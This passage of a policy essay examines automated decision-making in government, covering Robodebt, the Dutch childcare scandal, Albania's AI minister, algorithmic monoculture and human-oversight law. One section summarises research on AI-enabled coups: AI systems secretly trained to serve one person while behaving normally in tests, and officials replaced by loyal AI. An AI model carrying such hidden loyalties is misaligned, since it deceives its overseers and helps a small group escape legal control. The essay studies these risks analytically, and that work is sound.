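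Staff who dealt with the public had also noticed the errors. In January 2017, a worker told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts and that officers were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already provided. The department dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it was introducing a manual check at the time.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in the same month. Officials concealed how the 2014 legal advice had come about and falsely claimed that they had changed the scheme in response to it. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. In a follow-up report two years later, the Ombudsman found significant progress on earlier recommendations and asked for clearer letters about averaging and penalties. This oversight may have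 made the letters easier to understand, but it did not change the rule.

### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings did not stop it

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, and ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times, the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging in 431 cases. It accepted the method in another 114, but the inquiry found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

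The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor followed them in other cases. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have moved the argument to the second tier, where the public could see it. By accepting each defeat, the department could keep applying its rule to everyone who had not appealed. In Ostrom's terms, the tribunal had power over operational decisions but too little influence over the rule behind them.

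Carney left the tribunal in September 2017, when the government did not renew his position. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to conclude that the government was trying to avoid scrutiny. Carney was then free to criticise the scheme publicly, and his 2018 journal article helped prompt officials to seek advice from an outside law firm. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft completed nor acted on it. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, reached a similar view in September 2019.

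### What the Royal Commission found

The royal commission into Robodebt, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, published its report in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that officials had dishonestly tried to hide the scheme's weak legal basis, and it criticised four supervisory bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, for doing so little to hinder it. It also heard that several people had died by suicide after the government claimed they owed money.

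The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for agencies to explain in plain language when they use automated decisions and to let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit such systems and a public record of important tribunal rulings on benefits. Such a record would have made it much harder for the department's 431 tribunal losses to go unnoticed by outsiders.

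Individual accountability has been limited. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

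Compensation has also been slow. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of them new to the victims' lawyers. These led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in June 2026. The court expects the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

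### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters in the years before 2020. It often demanded a whole year's childcare benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid bill. Software scored applications for risk and helped choose which ones officials examined. For years it counted the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

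The software had less formal power in the Netherlands than in Australia. It recommended people for investigation, while officials accused them and set the repayments. This did not protect the parents, because officials applied the repayment rule very strictly, and the country's highest administrative court, which had the power to end that approach, upheld it for years, until October 2019. In Australia, tribunals often interpreted the law correctly but had little effect.

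People designed both systems and defended them against criticism. They chose the averaging formula and the risk factors, and they could have withdrawn either at any time. The two affairs are therefore evidence of lost accountability rather than self-organisation.

They do suggest how hard it would be to correct a harmful rule that nobody planned. The averaging rule could be stated in one sentence, and lawyers had objected in writing before it took effect, so investigators could later find the memos and question the people who wrote them. If several AI systems had gradually developed a similar rule by responding to one another, there might be no memo to find and no official who had decided to adopt it.

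### Agents that act for agencies

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI to help meet people's expectations of public services. It describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems of several AI agents that divide up a task and pursue a goal with little supervision. A person sets the goal and the limits but does not direct each step.

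In the benefits office from earlier sections, a manager might tell a group of agents to clear the backlog of incomplete claims without closing any file in under 30 days. The agents could inform officials, recommend refusals or make decisions, depending on their limits. They might also set rules in practice, for example by deciding which documents count as proof of rent. The manager could overrule all of this, but would first have to notice it. Checking that the agents had kept to the 30-day limit would not show the manager that they had started to reject handwritten receipts.

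The working group's members come from governments with different laws and technical resources, but they agree that AI's abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. The group's task is to work out how governments should govern with agents in practice, which suggests that many are still at an early stage.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), its main function would be to manage and award all public contracts, making the process "100% free of corruption". The Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes the job as overseeing those contracts. If Diella only oversees contracts, it might flag suspicious bids for an official to examine instead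 of deciding who wins.

Later that month, the government described a more modest role for Diella in a speech to parliament, defending the system as a helper for people rather than a replacement (Fortune, 2025). Diella appeared on a screen as a woman in traditional dress and was presented as part of a push for transparency. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that other people may write Diella's script. The actor whose face the system uses told DW that she sometimes worried about what it would say, and she has gone to court over the use of her image.

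Speeches are therefore weak evidence about who decides on contracts. To find out, an auditor would need records of real tenders that show what the system recommended and how often officials chose a different bidder. People formally remain in charge, since the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and he can presumably change or withdraw it. But a company that loses a contract needs an official or court that can re-examine the bids.

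Software may also fail to end corruption as promised. It cannot take a bribe, but people still decide what each contract requires. An official who wanted to favour a road builder could demand experience that only that builder had, and even an impartial system would then choose it. As in the Dutch student grants agency, power would move to the people who set the criteria.

### AI that helps write laws

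Albania also uses AI to translate its legislation and align it with European Union law, as Brojka (2026) explains in *AI in public Procurement*. This could save years of work, because a country that wants to join the EU has to adopt a vast body of rules. Formally, the system recommends text, which lawyers can correct and parliament can amend or reject.

But once parliament passes the text, it governs later cases, so an unnoticed choice of wording could have lasting effects. Suppose an EU law protects "workers", and the software picks an Albanian word that normally covers only people with permanent contracts. A lawyer checking thousands of pages might miss this, and seasonal farm workers would lose the protection unless one of them sued and a court interpreted the law more broadly.

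The government has also planned 83 AI assistants, one for each of the governing party's members of parliament. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would record sessions, summarise what members had missed and suggest responses during debates, and the government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. Each member could ignore the assistant's advice. But the party has a majority, so if all 83 assistants ran on the same model and favoured the same interpretation of a bill, they could influence most of the votes in parliament in the same direction.

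### A flood of AI-written requests

Members of the public also use AI when they deal with government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies whether this is overwhelming public services. The paper defines "agentic flooding" as AI increasing the number or complexity of requests enough to put a service under serious strain. Its definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

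The study covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. AI models searched for cases, and a person checked them. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by officials or another reputable source that AI was involved. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified, across 11 jurisdictions. In 58 cases, officials said AI was involved.

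Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people submitted AI-generated medical certificates to get disability benefits. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a surge in AI-written ones.

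Most people in the dataset were acting in good faith. In 87% of cases, AI helped them write legally sophisticated text and they handled the rest of the process themselves. Longer or more complex requests appeared in 76 cases and an increase in the number of requests in 50, with 42 cases involving both.

The data cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials may also blame AI for a rise that has another cause, such as a benefit cut that prompts more challenges. But they would also miss some real cases, because a short online form filled in by an AI agent looks like any other. Schmitz and colleagues claim only that flooding is probably happening widely.

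### A possible loop between claimants and agencies

Governments responded to the pressure in just over half of the cases. In 14 cases they made it harder to send requests, and in 21 they introduced AI tools. In Britain, for example, AI tools help analyse public comments on local development plans, and in Brazil they help detect fake medical certificates. The British tools inform planners, who can still read the comments themselves. The Brazilian tools' results are probably more like recommendations, since an official still has to decide what to do about a suspicious certificate.

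This could become a loop that nobody designed. People use AI to write more appeals, so an agency uses AI to sort them. People then use better AI to write appeals that get through the sorting, and the agency automates more of the process to keep up. The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to write to an agency | Observed, mostly through chatbots that write text |
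| The agency receives more requests, or more complex ones | Observed, but AI's share of the increase is unknown |
| The agency adopts AI tools in response | Observed in 21 of the 84 cases |
| The tools replace officials as decision-makers | Not typical, since nearly all the tools handle one step of a process |
| People use AI to get past the agency's tools | Possible, but the study did not measure how people reacted |
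| The agency automates further in reply | A prediction |

Some evidence therefore supports the first half of the loop, but the second half, in which people could lose control, is still speculative. A government can also interrupt the loop at many points, for example by hiring staff, capping the number of requests per person or replacing open text boxes with short forms.

Schmitz and colleagues expect such responses to be enough in most cases, because governments have coped with earlier surges in similar ways, but they are more concerned about the side effects. Fees and compulsory appointments work quickly, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. A man who works two jobs may give up a valid housing claim if he has to attend an office on a weekday morning. Redesigning the service would avoid this, but it can take years, so a government that waits for a crisis will probably charge a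 fee instead.

The researchers' optimism about the workload is reasonable, but people could still lose control. An agency could stop its backlog from growing by letting software refuse more claims. Its records would show shorter waiting times, but they would not show the harm unless someone tracked how many of those refusals were wrong.

### The case for automating more

Many people never receive help they are entitled to because applying is too difficult. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate this, or even keep applications difficult on purpose. AI could explain the rules to claimants, fill in their forms and track deadlines. Agencies could also use information they already have to pay some benefits without an application. Removing small obstacles can make a big difference. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports from residents rose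 by 33%.

Software can also treat people more consistently than officials do. Two claimants with identical payslips should get the same answer whichever office they visit. A program can guarantee this, whereas hundreds of tired officials may reach different answers.

Robodebt was also consistent, which made it more harmful because it repeated one error in hundreds of thousands of cases. But because the system had used the same method throughout and kept records, the government could eventually identify the affected debts, cancel them and return the money. Nobody could do that for a Dutch student whom a grants official had turned down decades earlier for owning a car. Automation is therefore safest where someone regularly tests the rule on real cases and has the authority to suspend it.

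### Whether AI would improve bureaucracy

Better tools might not lead to better decisions if officials have no reason to use them well. This is the main point of a 2026 exchange between Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and the economist James Broughel. Caputo describes bureaucracy as society's way of perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale, and argues that AI could improve all four. He also thinks it could make agencies easier for outsiders to understand.

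*A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026), a reply to Caputo, agrees that government will need shared formal rules and rejects the idea that people's AI agents could negotiate millions of private deals instead. But Broughel thinks Caputo overlooks incentives. An agency that has already made up its mind could use AI to write a more impressive justification, which might have little to do with its real reasons. Government would then become more active but no more effective.

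Broughel's main example is how US agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and a court can strike down the final rule if the agency ignored an important comment. The process can work well. A government watchdog surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Broughel thinks comments have been useful partly because good ones took a lot of work to write, so a detailed technical comment suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject.

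If AI can write such a comment for almost nothing, officials can no longer tell which comments come from people with real knowledge. They may start to discount all of them, which gives well-informed people less reason to write. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognise a good car will not pay enough for one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Fake comments were a problem before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated.

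Some evidence already supports this prediction. Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches after apparent floods of AI-written text. It is unclear how many useful comments they lost. An agency could also check commenters' identities, although this would not help it recognise expertise.

Caputo accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary and that agencies need the right incentives. But he expects AI to help create those incentives, because legislators, courts and the public could use it to examine what agencies do. For example, a member of parliament with a small staff could compare thousands of decisions and ask why one region refuses twice as many claims as another.

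Robodebt tests both arguments. The department had information about the problems, since its own colleagues had warned it about the law and its pilot had shown the errors. A better system for gathering facts would have changed little while managers wanted savings and feared bad news, which supports Broughel. Caputo's outside reviewers might have noticed the pattern in the tribunal's rulings within days, but those rulings were private, and AI cannot help the public examine records that a government does not release.

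## What concentrated influence over decisions would look like

AI could concentrate influence over decisions in three ways. Many institutions could rely on the same model, a few people could control the models that institutions rely on, or automated systems could shape one another's decisions in a way that nobody controls. These can occur together, but the evidence for each would be different.

Suppose housing benefit offices across a country begin to refuse more claims from people with irregular earnings. If a shared model is the cause, the offices that use it will refuse similar claims, while offices with a different model may not. If someone has changed the model's instructions, refusals will probably jump on a particular date. If the offices' software is reacting to landlords' and banks' software, refusals may rise gradually and keep rising even after the offices replace their model.

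| Form | What an auditor might find | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Many institutions rely on one model | Offices with the same model make the same close calls and the same mistakes | The law is clear, or the offices have similar cases |
| A few people control the models | Decisions change in many places just after a new instruction or model version | A new policy took effect on the same date |
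| Systems interact and nobody controls the result | The pattern continues after one institution replaces its software | The software was never the cause |

### One algorithm for many employers

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same model by many decision-makers, so that their errors and biases coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even without a comparable disaster, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

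In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

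If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would usually get that evaluator's first choice. Under several common assumptions about how errors arise, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Comparing the accuracy of the algorithm and the evaluator would therefore not measure this benefit of a second opinion.

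At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used human evaluators. Under some other assumptions there is no loss. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in a more general version of the model, when firms choose their own advisers, the total value of their hires is always at least half the best possible. This requires advice that is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly, so the guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased.

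*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends the argument to courts, warning that an algorithm that improves one court's decisions could make the legal system's decisions worse if every court used it. This does not follow directly from the hiring model, because judges do not compete for a limited supply of cases. A more relevant danger for courts and benefits offices is that a shared mistake is harder to notice. Someone may ask why two offices treat similar claims differently, but offices that make the same mistake will treat those claims alike.

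### Whether the same people would lose everywhere

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes another common fear, that a person rejected by one employer's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and a runner-up at one firm can still get the next job. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes the decisions than when 90 do.

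This is a good answer for jobs and rented flats, where the number available is roughly fixed. It is weaker for benefits, because an office can refuse any number of people. A claimant's second chance is usually an appeal panel, which is less likely to catch the office's mistake if it uses the same model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a labour market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly, the figure would have been under 1%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because independent human recruiters would also tend to reject the least suitable applicants. The result concerns interviews, so it does not contradict Hedden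 and Raghavan's point about the number of jobs.

### How often two offices would agree

A simple calculation illustrates how the spread of models could affect decisions. Suppose that many offices face a choice between two equally defensible options, as the analysts did in Anthropic's trial. The calculation assumes that:

- each model has one lean, chosen at random and independently of the other models' leans;
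- every office has the same follow rate, *f*;
- nothing else makes the offices agree, such as guidance from a ministry.

Let H be the sum of the squares of the models' shares. This is the chance that two randomly chosen offices use the same model. If they do, they agree when both follow its lean or both reject it, which has a probability of *f*² + (1 − *f*)². If they use different models, they agree half the time. Together, this gives:

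probability of agreement = 1/2 + H(2*f* − 1)² ÷ 2

If three models have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of their squared shares is H = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With the trial's follow rate of 86%, two offices would agree about 60% of the time. If every office used one model, H would be 1 and they would agree about 76% of the time.

The effect is easier to see across a whole country. With a single model, about 86 of every 100 offices would be expected to choose the same option. With three models, the result would depend on which of them happened to lean the same way. Each of these four cases is equally likely:

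| Models' leans | Expected split among 100 offices |
|---|---|
| All three favour the same option | 86 to 14 |
| The model with a 20% share differs from the others | 72 to 28 |
| The model with a 30% share differs from the others | 64 to 36 |
| The model with a 50% share differs from the others | 50 to 50 |

The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because no study has tested its assumptions across institutions. The follow rate comes from a single trial, and officials might follow an ordinary agent less often.

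### Why rival models may not be independent

The most doubtful assumption is that different models lean independently of one another. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies. Better models could therefore make an office's decisions more accurate while making its remaining mistakes more similar to those of other offices.

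In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that models from three rival companies also make similar errors in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who thinks an event is unlikely will be wrong in the same direction if it happens.

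Spiro also checked whether people on the forecasting site Metaculus moved toward the models' views after ChatGPT appeared. He found no clear sign of this after accounting for both people and models moving toward the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

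Neither study measured which way models lean between two defensible options. But if rival models leaned the same way 80% of the time instead of 50%, agreement in the three-model example would rise from 60% to about 69%. Buying models from several companies would then add less diversity than the companies' market shares suggest.

### One instruction, thousands of decisions

Companies and agencies can steer a model through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Suppose a ministry adds one sentence to the prompt used in all its benefits offices, telling the model to protect public money when the evidence is evenly balanced. If officials followed the model as often as the analysts did, they would refuse about 86% of evenly balanced claims. If the sentence instead told the model to favour claimants, they would refuse about 14%.

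An appeal panel reviewing any one of these refusals might find nothing wrong with it. The sentence would work much like a rule, although parliament had never debated it and officials might not know it existed.

A developer can also make a model favour one side through training. This bias is harder to detect than one written into a prompt, because an auditor can read the prompt but has to infer a trained bias from the model's behaviour. The developer may not have intended it. In Anthropic's trial, the agent usually made the same choices even when nobody had assigned it a side.

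In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) considers whether people could use this influence openly. Citizens might vote on parts of the prompt that guides their government's AI agents, and the prompt could also include the country's constitution. Officials would still have discretion in individual cases, but voters would have less need to trust them to carry out politicians' promises.

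Lasser also warns that this could make government decisions so alike that one bad instruction would cause failures everywhere. Companies could still train biases into their models, which would give the companies a kind of power that Lasser thinks no unelected body should have. Voters could also read an instruction without knowing its effects, because two models might interpret "be fair to taxpayers" differently, and an update could change the interpretation after the vote.

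### Small groups that use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a more extreme danger, that a small group could use AI to seize a state. Coups have usually required help from many people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI could do their work, the group would need far fewer human allies.

Davidson and colleagues identify three main risks. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader rather than to the law. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve a particular person while behaving normally in tests, revealing this loyalty only later. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to do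 these things.

This argument is about future systems, and nobody has observed such a coup. Unlike in gradual disempowerment, someone would intend the outcome, so investigators might find evidence such as unexplained training runs, unusual access rights or instructions that put one person above the law, but the plotters would have good reason to destroy it.

The argument is strongest if one group gets far ahead of everyone else. If rival companies and governments have AI of similar quality, they could use it to detect or resist a plot. Secret loyalties would be dangerous even without a large lead, because every copy of a model that an army or government had bought could have the same hidden flaw.

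### Unequal access to agents

People outside government can also gain influence if they have better AI agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) identifies three kinds of inequality: some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some can afford only one while others run thousands. These differences can reinforce one another.

A tenant might use a free AI agent to challenge a planning decision, while a property company could use hundreds of more capable agents to read every earlier ruling, draft objections and respond to each change within minutes. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced agents consistently got better deals when negotiating with weaker ones. They also warn that public services could begin to design their procedures for agents, which would put people without one at a disadvantage.

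Agents could also reduce inequality. Wealthy people already have lawyers and accountants, so a cheap agent might help poorer people more. The many good-faith requests in the study of agentic flooding partly support this. Sharp and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger. The outcome probably depends on whether a basic agent is good enough for most official tasks or whether a better one still gives its user an advantage.

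### Which models governments use

Public data on government use of AI are too limited to calculate H for any country. The United States publishes one of the most detailed inventories. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), civilian agencies listed 3,611 uses, about twice as many as the year before. Microsoft's Copilot appeared in 102 of them and Anthropic's Claude in 25. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

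These figures count uses rather than decisions, so a tool that ten people try once a month and a tool that handles thousands of claims a day each get one entry. Readers also cannot tell from a product name such as Copilot which model produced a particular answer.

The inventory is missing information about many of its 445 "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. According to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, agencies filled in the supplier's name for only 115 of these, and some of the entries are as vague as "AI Service Provider". The entries for two tools used to process Social Security benefits list Microsoft and OpenAI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the required information about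 how agencies manage the risks.

Software that a government builds itself may still depend on an outside model. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* gives the example of Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses to public consultations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An auditor would need to know both who built a tool and which model it runs on. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes long-standing problems with obtaining data rights and monitoring performance when agencies buy technology. These problems could make even those basic facts hard to find out.

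### Rival companies and the option to switch

Several companies are competing for government work, which makes permanent control by one of them less likely. US agencies can use USAi, a government platform, to compare models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI and add their own safeguards (FedTech, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US agencies through 2028 (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic made a new model available on its own government platform (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

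Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows the value of alternatives and the power of a few decision-makers. GovExec reports that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Trump administration then told agencies to stop using its software. A federal judge later found the government's actions illegal, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week after that report, a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

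In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable two models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. An office that relied on either model could have lost access to it through a decision it had no part in.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, offer better protection against this because a provider cannot withdraw or alter the copy on an office's own computers. Sharp and colleagues note that running such a model well takes computing power and expertise that a small town might not have. And if every office downloaded the same model, they would still make the same errors.

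Offices can also adapt a model to local needs, for example by adding instructions about rural incomes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that in data science contests, the choices people made themselves remained diverse, while those they left to AI converged on common defaults. This suggests that local adjustment would preserve variety mainly on questions that staff thought to answer themselves.

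Using different models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Governments could choose models that disagree, or combine several into one system. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a combined system could match or outperform separate models, though they are unsure whether it would be practical.

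### Patterns that continue without anyone in control

Competition offers less protection when the pattern comes from how systems interact. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers and their choices affected prices, capacities and ratings. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day. Whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not the mix of models.

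In such a market, an auditor who looked only at the models' shares could miss the cause. For example, if high ratings brought a carrier more business, and more business raised its ratings, switching models might change little. The auditor would also have to test the rating system.

The same could be true of the benefits office, the landlords and the banks. A government could ask the landlords to ignore benefit flags for three months and see whether fewer people lost their credit. If so, the flags were probably part of the loop. Otherwise, the auditor could remove a different connection next.

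### Indicators that an auditor could track

No single measure covers all three forms of concentration, but most of the useful ones need only ordinary records and test cases.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per model | Record the model and version used for each decision | One model informs most decisions under several product names |
| Agreement on close cases | Give many offices the same invented files | Offices that share a model agree much more than others |
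| Follow rate | Vary the software's recommendation at random in test files | Officials nearly always choose what the software favours |
| Control of instructions | List who can edit prompts and log every change | A few people can change many offices' decisions unnoticed |
| Effect of updates | Compare decisions just before and after each new version | Refusals jump although the law and the claims are the same |
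| Time needed to switch | Practise working with another model, or with none | The office cannot function without its usual provider |
| Independence of appeals | Compare the models used for decisions and appeals | Both stages use the same one |
| Unequal access | Compare similar claims made with and without good agents | People with better agents win far more often |

The test files should be close cases, because models should agree when the law is clear. An auditor also has to decide how much agreement to expect, which is the main concern of *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong 68% of the time. But if the same fifth of the questions are too hard for both, this will happen 100% of the time, even though neither model has influenced the other.

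The best comparison would be with the decisions officials made on the same files before they had AI. Agencies would need to collect those decisions before they introduce the software, because later there may be no office left that works without it.

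## Whether legal duties of human oversight work

An auditor with good records could measure how much software influences decisions. Most existing laws rely on a simpler safeguard, a person who takes part in an important decision or can step in afterwards. How well this works depends on what that person can notice and change.

### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the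 decision.

The word "solely" suggests that the rule can easily be avoided by letting someone else make the final decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a version of this in *Case C‑634/21* in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the exact factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

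Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

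Under a narrower reading, in which only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have had to explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The court's reasoning about SCHUFA scores could also apply to a benefits office that flags people for irregular earnings. If landlords nearly always turn down anyone with a flag, the flag could count as a decision, even though a landlord signs each refusal. Banks followed low SCHUFA scores almost every time, but the court set no minimum percentage, so it is unclear whether the 86% of the time that analysts followed the agent in Anthropic's trial would be enough. The case also involved separate organisations, so it does not settle what happens when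 an official confirms a recommendation from the office's own software.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group. An early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that governments had agreed their position on the wider package, but the European Parliament must also agree before anything becomes law.

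### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act contains a more detailed duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

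- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these areas could lead to someone losing their freedom.

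Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to catch errors, but it sets no minimum share that they must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that its duty on automation bias is to enable awareness, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also give its overseers training, authority and support. Neither this requirement nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per case.

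The oversight rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The reason given is delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installs software in December 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before the duty applies.

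### Instructions to US agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the US president, issued a memo on government use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. According to the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, this means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The definition is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, because it can cover a recommendation that an official has to approve.

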